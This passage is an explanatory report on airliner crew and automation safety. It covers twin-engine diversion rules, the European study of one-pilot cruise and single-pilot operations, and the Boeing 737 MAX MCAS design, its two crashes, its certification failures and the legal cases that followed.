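Regulators could use this method because single shutdowns are common enough to count. At the 0.02 threshold, 250,000 engine-hours would produce about five shutdowns, too few for a precise rate, but the count continues after approval. Defense Daily calculates that at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an eight-hour twin-engine flight would have one about every 6,200 flights. With 1,000 such flights a day, that is roughly one a week, nearly always followed by a safe landing.

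Boeing wanted the 777 approved for 180 minutes on the day of delivery, before it had a service record. The FAA agreed to consider extensive ground and flight tests instead, together with evidence that Boeing had removed the faults that had caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft. According to Smithsonian Magazine, European regulators still held their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year.

### Shared causes

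Multiplying the engines' failure probabilities accounts only for independent failures, but when airliners have lost all their engines, the failures have mostly had a shared cause. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar. All three lost their oil, and the crew got back to Miami only by restarting the one they had shut down first. The third engine gave little protection because the mechanics had made the same mistake on it.

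Fuel problems can also make both engines lose power. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic after mechanics had fitted mismatched parts to one engine. The crew did not recognise the leak and opened a valve that let fuel from the other side feed it. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided to a runway in the Azores. In 2008 ice in the fuel system starved both engines of a British Airways 777 within seconds of each other, just short of Heathrow.

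Even if only a small proportion of engine failures have a shared cause, they can account for most double failures. Suppose, for illustration, that one shutdown in a thousand has a cause that also stops the second engine. On the eight-hour flight above, the chance of losing both engines to a shared cause is 0.00032 ÷ 1,000, or about 3 in 10 million. That is about 17 times the chance of losing both to independent failures. If both engines stopped together, keeping the aircraft closer to an airport would do little to reduce this risk.

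When one engine fails, the other can also become more likely to fail, because it has to work harder. In 2018 the FAA withdrew part of the permission it had given some 787s, cutting their limit from 330 minutes to 140. Rolls-Royce had found that long periods at high thrust could crack compressor blades in certain engines.

For these reasons the FAA never relied on the shutdown rate alone. In its 1985 guidance, it warned that poor maintenance could invalidate the assumptions behind an aircraft's approval. The 2007 rule restricts airlines from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit, and requires separate technicians or additional checks when they can't avoid it. Airlines must also monitor oil consumption and carry enough fuel to divert at low altitude after losing cabin pressure. The aircraft needs at least three independent electrical generators, and its cargo fire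 suppression must last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes.

Twin-engined ocean flights by US airlines and others grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA reports that the engine shutdown rate fell over the same period to less than half its 1980s level. Better engines would have produced some of that improvement anyway, but the rules gave manufacturers and airlines a strong reason to find the cause of every shutdown.

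### Why the last pilot is different

In both cases regulators could count failures. They could measure engine shutdowns directly, while the evidence on crew size was rougher and came from comparing accident records. Regulators also relaxed the rules in steps. Two-person crews flew small jets on short routes for more than a decade before they flew the largest long-haul aircraft. The FAA can legally amend a type certificate if safety requires it, but restoring the flight engineer to a cockpit with no engineer's panel would cost far more than shortening a diversion limit.

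Both changes also left the aircraft with a backup. If one engine failed, another was still running. Automation did most of the flight engineer's job and either pilot could reach every control, so one could still land if the other collapsed. Proposals to fly with fewer than two pilots would weaken that protection, and removing the last pilot would end it. A controller on the ground might take over, but only if the radio link and the aircraft's own systems were still working.

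Removing the last pilot also makes it harder to count failures safely. The FAA could learn from hundreds of engine shutdowns because the second engine had kept them from becoming crashes. A pilot aboard an automated aircraft would protect it in a similar way, but the pilot's interventions are harder to interpret than engine shutdowns. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by NASA, with the FAA, that set out to "quantify the human pilot contribution" by observing different crew configurations.

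Automated pilots could still be introduced gradually, for example on cargo flights over empty country, but each step would need a much lower failure rate than an engine's. An engine that stops once in 50,000 hours is reliable enough to cross an ocean because the plane has another one. If an automated pilot failed at that rate and every failure caused a crash, it would have fatal accidents about 200 times as often as today's airliners.

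## One pilot in cruise: the European study and the unions' opposition

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller step than removing the last pilot. Two pilots would still fly the take-off, climb, approach and landing, but during cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), and a plainer name is one-pilot cruise. Airlines could do without the extra pilots they carry on long flights, but for hours at a time no second pilot would be awake to check the first.

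### Two pilots doing the work of four

On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four pilots, who take turns to sleep while two stay at the controls. If only one had to be at the controls, two pilots could get as much time off as four do now. The table shows how the hours divide on a ten-hour cruise if pilots share them equally.

| Crew | Pilots at the controls | Time at the controls, each | Time off, each |
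|---|---|---|---|
| Three pilots | Two | 6 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min |
| Four pilots | Two | 5 h | 5 h |
| Two pilots, one-pilot cruise | One | 5 h | 5 h |

The manufacturers had in mind segments of 120 to 150 minutes, so a ten-hour cruise would fit four of the longer ones. The resting pilot could not sleep for a whole segment, because it also has to include time to wake up, recover from grogginess and hear what has happened on the flight.

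*Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), a commentary by specialists in aviation medicine, lists the industry's reasons for having one pilot in cruise: lower costs and longer sleep on board, which would make longer flights possible. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, describes the same aims as fewer pilots and longer duty time "at zero cost".

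The savings are less certain than either side implies. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined an airline's costs by category and found that most would stay the same. Training would cost more, and someone would have to pay for new cockpit systems. But they assumed that regulators would keep the current limits on pilots' flying hours. An airline saves on pilots' pay only if two pilots may fly a route that now requires three or four, and allowing that probably means changing those limits. The finding is therefore a poor guide to what airlines could save if regulators allowed it.

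European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the cockpit during cruise for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. One-pilot cruise would roughly triple the time the other pilot spends alone and make it a routine part of the flight.

### The European study

EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, a leaflet about the study, says that Europe's main manufacturers had worked on the idea separately and were confident they could make it safe enough. EASA wanted its own assessment before changing any rules. It gave the work to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, and partners including its German counterpart, DLR, with a budget of €930,000. They were to assess whether one-pilot cruise could be as safe as flying with two pilots.

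The researchers reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared how one pilot and two pilots would cope with a list of situations, from a fuel leak to an unruly passenger. The results, published in June 2025, are the researchers' conclusions and do not bind EASA.

*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) used 6,300 of 6,645 complete survey responses. The experiments involved only nine crews (18 pilots) in an Airbus A350 simulator and five crews (ten pilots) in an A320 simulator, so they could reveal problems but not measure how often those problems would occur.

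### If the lone pilot collapses

With two pilots awake, one can take over if the other becomes incapacitated, meaning too ill or impaired to fly safely. In US accident investigators' data from the 1980s, scheduled airlines had 51 cases of incapacitation, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare. Rutten and colleagues estimate the probability at between about 6 in 100 million and 1 in a million per flight hour for pilots aged 55 to 64. For pilots under 45, the upper estimate is about 6 in 100 million. These figures are approximate because the researchers derived them from deaths and hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease in the general population, adjusted for pilots' better health.

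Even the highest estimate would be tolerable if the sleeping pilot nearly always took over in time. Suppose that incapacitation has a probability p per hour and that the attempt to recover from it fails with probability q. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure,

p × q ≤ 1 in a billion, so with p = 1 in a million, q ≤ 1 in 1,000.

With the lower estimate for the same age group, a failure rate of about 1 in 60 would be enough. According to Simons and colleagues, the standard method for deciding whether a pilot is medically fit to fly already assumes that a second pilot cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000, which is close to the stricter figure. They argue that one-pilot cruise would need a new method.

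A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is much easier to test than a rate of one failure per billion hours. By the 3/T rule, about 3,000 simulated incapacitations without a failed recovery would be enough, provided the simulations were realistic. Neither of the project's experiments simulated the lone pilot becoming incapacitated.

Recovery has to begin with someone or something noticing. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues made this the standard for any replacement and found no equipment that met it. The benchmark is a single experiment more than 50 years old, but the alternatives have obvious weaknesses:

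- Heart-rate sensors pick up false signals when the wearer moves or talks, and a pilot can be impaired while the heart beats normally.
- Cameras that track the eyes can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light interfere with them.
- Electrodes that record brain activity can distinguish sleep from concentration, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them at work.
- Software can watch for missing or illogical control inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time.

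Making any of these systems more sensitive also produces more false alarms. A button that the pilot must press at intervals, like the dead man's switch on a train, partly avoids this problem. But train drivers can learn to operate such a switch almost automatically, and on an Australian train in 2003 the pedal stayed down after the driver was incapacitated.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, they would find out after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the colleague took in the 1971 study. They might also miss a pilot who was confused but still talking. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

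The aircraft would have to handle problems on its own in the meantime. Much of the equipment for this exists. Some airliners can already descend automatically after losing cabin pressure and steer themselves away from another aircraft. Cruise is also the safest time for a pilot to be absent because the ground is far away. Responding to an engine fire is harder to automate, because someone has to shut down the burning engine quickly and shutting down the wrong one could be disastrous.

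Pilots are impaired far more often than they collapse. In the survey, they reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, roughly 2,000 times the highest estimate for sudden collapse. The questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation, so this rate probably includes a lot of ordinary tiredness. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment they had encountered, 1,619 mentioned fatigue. Pilots who cared about the issue may also have been more likely to respond, especially as unions helped to distribute the survey.

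### Waking up to an engine fire

People who have just woken up think and react less well for a while, an effect called sleep inertia. In the studies the researchers reviewed, it lasted up to 35 minutes. If the lone pilot needs help, the resting pilot may therefore reach the controls within a few minutes but take much longer to be fully useful.

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues tested this in the A320 simulator (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, 2025). Crews arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30 a.m. the first officer put on a sleeping mask in the cockpit seat, with electrodes recording sleep, and the captain flew alone.

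For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes and the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full 150 minutes, and their engine fire started 40 minutes later. The table gives the average time from the start of the fire to each action.

| Action | First officer just woken (three crews) | First officer awake for about an hour (two crews) |
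|---|---|---|
| Press the engine's fire button | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Clear the fire warning | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

Sleep inertia made no clear difference to the urgent actions. The non-urgent step of clearing the warning took longer, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes. However, one of the three woken first officers did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

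This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The researchers had wanted ten crews, each flying both versions, but after ten months of recruiting they had only five and could not run statistical tests. They blamed the shortfall on the lack of payment and the political sensitivity of the subject, among other things. The electrodes recorded the sleep of two of the woken pilots, and both woke from light sleep, which causes less inertia than deep sleep. The experiment also measured speed, although inertia tends to affect accuracy more.

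The captains who stayed awake may have been the greater worry. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. They were also bored, and people who supervise AI systems can lose attention in the same way. The captains could not use their usual remedies such as coffee and snacks, and some moved around less for fear of waking their colleague. Since no crew flew the same schedule with both pilots awake, it is unclear how much of the fatigue came from being alone and how much from the early start.

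It also did not cover the hours when staying awake is hardest. Simons and colleagues found no adequate data on how alert a lone pilot would be between two and six in the morning, when many long flights are in mid-cruise.

### Decisions without a second opinion

The A350 experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), examined judgement. Each of the nine crews made two flights. The more junior pilot flew alone while the captain waited outside the simulator. The captains were therefore wide awake when they returned, but the procedure still required them to watch for 15 minutes before touching anything or joining in decisions, as if they had been asleep.

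On the first flight, from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill off Portugal, lost consciousness, recovered and then had a heart attack. Four pilots called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin, and the other five did so only after the heart attack.

One of those who waited turned towards Lisbon, having missed a notice that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The two pilots found the mistake only after the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together. They went to Faro instead, losing a few minutes. The example supports the case for a second pilot, but two pilots can still make this mistake. In another crew, the captain had already returned and still chose Lisbon at first, having overlooked the same kind of notice.

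On the second flight, two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic between Scotland and Iceland. One pilot flying alone accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure. A warning sounded, and the pilot switched the autopilot back on, later blaming the high workload for the mistake. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating for mental effort while flying alone was 7.9, compared with 3.0 on the first flight. Two pilots rated the hydraulic failure 10 and two rated it 0.

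Most captains broke the 15-minute rule when there was an emergency. Five of the nine did so on the first flight and six on the second, mostly to help with calculations or decisions. Some junior pilots put off choosing an airport until the captain could take part, and one flew on towards Iceland, away from the alternatives in Britain. In eight of the 18 flights the junior pilot decided on a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in four of those the crew later changed the airport.

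Several feared problems did not appear. Most pilots found the medical emergency manageable alone. All nine diagnosed the hydraulic failures correctly and worked through the checklists carefully. The returning captains rated their grasp of the situation higher than the lone pilots rated theirs, though people who have missed something may not know it. Pilots also said the A350 made the task easier than an older aircraft would have, because its autopilot kept working after both failures.

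On real flights, pilots would have reasons to delay calling for help that the simulator lacked. Junior pilots said they would hesitate to wake a captain for what might be a false alarm. If the airline had planned the flight around both pilots getting their rest, interrupting that rest could also leave the crew unable to reach the destination within its permitted hours. Yet the experiment suggested that calling early kept the workload down.

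### Decompression and toilet breaks

The backup pilot is also exposed to some of the same dangers as the one at the controls, just as two engines can run out of the same fuel. If an airliner suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the people on board can think and act for about 15 to 30 seconds. An alert pilot can put on an oxygen mask in that time. A sleeping pilot would first have to wake up and understand the alarm, and Rutten and colleagues could not say whether 15 seconds would be enough. The resting pilot could wear a mask while sleeping, but it would make it harder to sleep well. An automatic descent would help, but the aircraft would take minutes to reach breathable air.

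Needing the toilet is a more ordinary problem, but it may be harder to solve. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, and the lone pilot can't leave the seat during the proposed segments, which last two to two and a half hours. A pilot with an upset stomach might have to wake the other and hand over at once, leaving a groggy pilot alone at the controls. Gastroenteritis came second only to fatigue among the problems that pilots named in the survey. Simons and colleagues considered nappies, urine collectors and special diets, and thought none of them acceptable for airline pilots. Several pilots in the A320 experiment expected needing the toilet to be a bigger problem than tiredness.

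Shorter segments would help with this and with boredom, but they would leave less time for sleep. In the A320 experiment, pilots took about 14 minutes to fall asleep and had to be awake 20 minutes before the end. Together these take up about 34 minutes of every segment, which is 23% of a 150-minute segment and 38% of a 90-minute one.

### Not demonstrated, but not shown unsafe

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main concerns were sleep inertia, detecting incapacitation, and the loss of cross-checking, by which each pilot catches the other's mistakes. They found no technology or procedure that fully replaced a second pilot in this role.

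That conclusion is weaker than a finding that one-pilot cruise is dangerous. The manufacturers said their aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, support handovers and reduce workload, but they did not give the researchers details. The report repeatedly notes that nobody could therefore estimate how well these systems would work. The simulators reproduced today's cockpits, so the experiments tested the proposal without the equipment meant to make it safe.

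The manufacturers may have had commercial reasons for keeping their designs private. But the applicant has to show an equivalent level of safety, and a regulator cannot give credit for a system it has not seen. The obstacle was partly that no available sensor matched a human colleague, and partly that evidence was missing about systems that may or may not solve the problem.

EASA had opened a rulemaking task on one-pilot cruise, RMT.0739, and the study was meant to inform it. Flights with a single pilot throughout were to come later. After the study came out, the flying magazine FLYER reported the European Cockpit Association's view that the idea had stalled, at least for now. A more capable "smart cockpit" remains a possible longer-term route.

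Collins Aerospace, an American equipment maker, is leading a project to detect when a lone pilot is incapacitated and land the aircraft safely, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The project's target is level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which means a worked-out concept but not yet a prototype.

### The unions' campaign

Pilots' unions have campaigned internationally to keep two pilots in the cockpit at all times. They submitted a paper to the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined the campaign.

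Fewer pilots per flight means fewer jobs, so the unions would have a reason to resist one-pilot cruise even if it were perfectly safe. In 1981 the American pilots' union argued for keeping the flight engineer on safety grounds, but the accident record did not support this argument. This time, researchers with no pilots' jobs to protect support the unions' main safety arguments. NLR and its partners identified the same gaps in monitoring and cross-checking. The specialists in aviation medicine agree, but their view is not fully independent of the NLR study because Simons worked on it too.

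There is also no accident record to settle the question, as there was for the flight engineer, because no airline has operated large jets with one pilot in cruise. Regulators already allow pilots to nap in flight, but the naps are too short to provide equivalent evidence.

The European Cockpit Association's argument that putting economic gains first has tended to harm safety is less persuasive. A commercial motive is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it doesn't show that a proposal is unsafe. Airlines wanted twin-engined aircraft on ocean routes to save fuel, for example, and engines became more reliable as regulators extended the limits.

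Other objections concern both safety and working conditions. Pilots in the A320 experiment pointed out that junior pilots learn by flying alongside experienced ones, and would have fewer chances to do so if one of the two was always asleep. Longer duty days affect pilots' working conditions, and they also affect passengers' safety if the crew is tired when it lands the aircraft.

Manufacturers answer that new equipment will make up for the missing pilot. A 2022 Airbus presentation listed what a suitable aircraft should do, including managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing the risk of error, helping the pilot deal with failures and allowing a safe toilet break. This list closely matches the objections. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, note that manufacturers did not explain how they would achieve these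 aims.

### One pilot for the whole flight

The same report covers single-pilot operation, in which an airliner would have one pilot for the whole flight. FLYER mentions that the head of Ryanair, a short-haul airline, has said he would like this. One-pilot cruise would do little for such an airline, because its flights are too short to need relief pilots.

If there is no second pilot resting on board, a pilot's incapacitation is much harder to deal with. It could happen just after take-off or just before landing, when the aircraft has only seconds to respond. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would have to detect the problem almost instantly, then abandon or complete the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. An airliner that is safe with one pilot must therefore be able to fly without any. The pilot would have little to do for long periods and would be there mainly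 to make decisions when something unforeseen happened.

A pilot on the ground could serve as the backup instead. If each ground pilot watched one flight, the airline would save nothing on salaries. If each watched several, they would face the same boredom and sudden bursts of work as a lone pilot in the air. The aircraft would also depend on a radio link that might fail or be attacked. A trained cabin crew member could also serve as the backup, but would need regular practice, and every flight would have to carry one.

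Some small jets, including the Cessna Citation 525, the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet, are certified to fly with one pilot, provided the cockpit keeps the equipment that regulators evaluated. Regulators accept a higher risk in aircraft of this size, partly because a crash would kill far fewer people. Applying the same rules to airliners would lower the safety standard for their passengers.

Regulators can also take back permission to fly with one pilot. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that had let single pilots fly about 1,250 Cessna Citations. Models such as the Citation 525 did not need the exemption because their type certificates already allow one pilot.

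## The Boeing 737 MAX and the question of liability

The proposals for one pilot in cruise would use automation to compensate for an absent pilot, whereas Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to compensate for a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX's automation. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing later accepted liability for the second crash, and the amount it has paid is some evidence on whether fear of lawsuits keeps manufacturers from replacing pilots.

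### How MCAS worked

The MAX, which entered service in 2017, is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines burn less fuel, but they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it grows too large the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The US accident investigation agency set out the sequence in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

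1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a set threshold.
2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

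If a faulty sensor kept giving a high reading, the cycle could go on indefinitely. To end it, the pilots had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches and then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at higher speeds and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because test pilots had found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

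### One sensor and four seconds

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, changing sides between flights. These sensors stick out into the airflow, where birds and airport equipment can damage them. An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing built for a military tanker, used two sensors and pushed the nose down only once per activation.

Boeing could use a single sensor on the MAX because it had classed a false activation as "major", a category that allows about one failure per 100,000 flight hours. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rules would have required a design in which no single failure could cause it.

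The rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. FAA guidance lets a manufacturer assume that a crew will respond correctly to a recognisable failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would take a false activation for a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault with a memorised procedure, and would react within about four seconds. Its pilots tested this in a simulator, but the engineers simulated only the stabiliser's movement. A real sensor failure would also shake the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not examined how these combined warnings would affect the pilots' response. Indonesian investigators quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* said that Boeing had also not considered repeated false activations.

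Boeing had some evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. One slow response doesn't prove that most pilots would be slow. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a review by US and foreign aviation authorities, found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

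The rating demanded a lot of pilots. Suppose false activations occurred once in 100,000 hours, as the "major" category allows. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours, the share of activations from which pilots failed to recover could be at most

(1 in 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 in 100,000) = 1 in 10,000.

Investigators examined three flights with false activations, and pilots recovered on only one. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots fail to recover, but two failures in three would be almost impossible if the true rate were anywhere near 1 in 10,000.

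Those pilots had also never heard of MCAS at the time of the first two of the three flights. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new could bring "greater certification and training impact". About three hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version on 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House Committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. Boeing's chief executive later said the company had aimed to tell pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and leave out details of its systems.

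### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. Indonesian investigators found that it had not been calibrated properly, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The sensor read about 20 degrees too high. On the flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew identify the problem. They used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The captain reported some of the alerts to maintenance staff but did not mention the switches.

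Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over six minutes. The pilots countered each movement with the switches on the control wheel, though they did not fully counter the last few, and they never used the cut-out switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong, according to The Jakarta Post (2019). They added that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for the crew to respond.

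The FAA then ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and use the cut-out switches. It also estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa and read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. This crew did use the cut-out switches, but they had not fully corrected the stabiliser first, so they had to keep pulling hard on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact the electric motor moved the stabiliser again, which suggests they had switched it back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

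Investigators disagree about how much this crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that US investigators replied that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash, although Aviation Week notes that pilots received instructions without formal training. The "major" rating assumed that ordinary crews would almost always respond well. The second crash is further evidence that they would not, even when warned, although the US investigators may be right that a better response would have saved the aircraft.

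### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA does not have the staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had initially kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both approvals in the last few months before certification.

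The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in pieces and gone to groups that did not talk to each other. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, the document the agency uses to examine unusual features. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers for the MAX, but none specifically for MCAS. The reviewers also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the redesign.

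Conflicts of interest were another concern. One Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan to play down the fact that MCAS was a new function. Another asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger it, and colleagues dismissed the question. Boeing told the House Committee that it had informed regulators of the expanded MCAS many times, and that FAA staff had watched it operate in flight tests.

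Delegation was probably only part of the problem. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department judged the system sound overall, and FAA guidance allowed Boeing's assumption about pilots. An FAA engineer who followed that guidance could have reached the same hazard rating.

### The 2020 reform and the return to service

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and to update it as the design changes. The FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it must review a manufacturer's assumptions about human responses before delegating work on new or critical features. It also approves each of these employees individually and can fine a company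 that puts improper pressure on them.

The FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again a month earlier, after 20 months on the ground. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and turns MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for every MAX pilot and changes to wiring, alerts and checklists. European regulators cleared the plane in January 2021.

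The pilots remain the backup when the sensors disagree, as they do with an automatic landing system that has only two channels. An aircraft without pilots would need another independent source of the same information. Its designers could not have rated a false activation of MCAS as merely "major", because nobody would have been there to correct it. In that respect, leaving out the pilots would have forced Boeing to build a safer MCAS.

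### The cases against Boeing

The US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, including $500 million for victims' families. Only one person, the former chief technical pilot, stood trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

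In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. A judge rejected a plea deal later that year. In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion for fines, compensation and safety improvements, according to Fortune (2025). The judge dismissed the charge that November.

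Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights in reaching the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, as Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Payments from a $444.5 million fund created by the 2025 agreement were due to begin in September, according to Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026). The fund amounts to about $1.3 million for each person killed.

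Boeing settled most of the families' civil claims privately. It also agreed to pay all proven compensatory damages for the Ethiopian crash. The *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2021) approved this agreement, limited any trial to the amount of compensation, and dismissed the participating families' claims against two suppliers. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing also promised not to blame the pilots or anyone else in those trials.

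Few families went to trial. The first jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of a UN consultant in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026 another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026), the award consisted of $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for her family's grief. Her family's lawyers plan to appeal the dismissal of punitive damages claims against Boeing executives and suppliers.

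In August 2026, a third jury awarded $29 million to the widow of a UN engineer, in what BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026) describes as one of the last civil suits. She heard Boeing accept 100% responsibility in open court, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian Air have also sued Boeing, accusing it of overstating the MAX's safety when it sold them the aircraft, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

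### Who pays after a crash

On most international flights, a passenger's family can claim first from the airline under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty. The airline must pay proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several major currencies), or roughly $200,000, per passenger, even if it did nothing wrong. This limit has applied since December 2024. The airline must also pay proven losses above the limit unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

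The convention covers deaths and injuries from an "accident" on board or while boarding or leaving the aircraft. A crash clearly qualifies, but the meaning of "accident" can be disputed when a passenger falls ill, as in a case the US Supreme Court declined to hear, reported in Law360's *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit*. Purely domestic flights come under national law, which in the United States usually requires claimants to prove negligence.

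The family can also sue the manufacturer. Under US and European product liability law, they generally have to show that the aircraft was defective and that the defect caused the death. A defect can be a flawed design, a manufacturing error in one aircraft or inadequate warnings. A new EU directive expressly counts software as a product.

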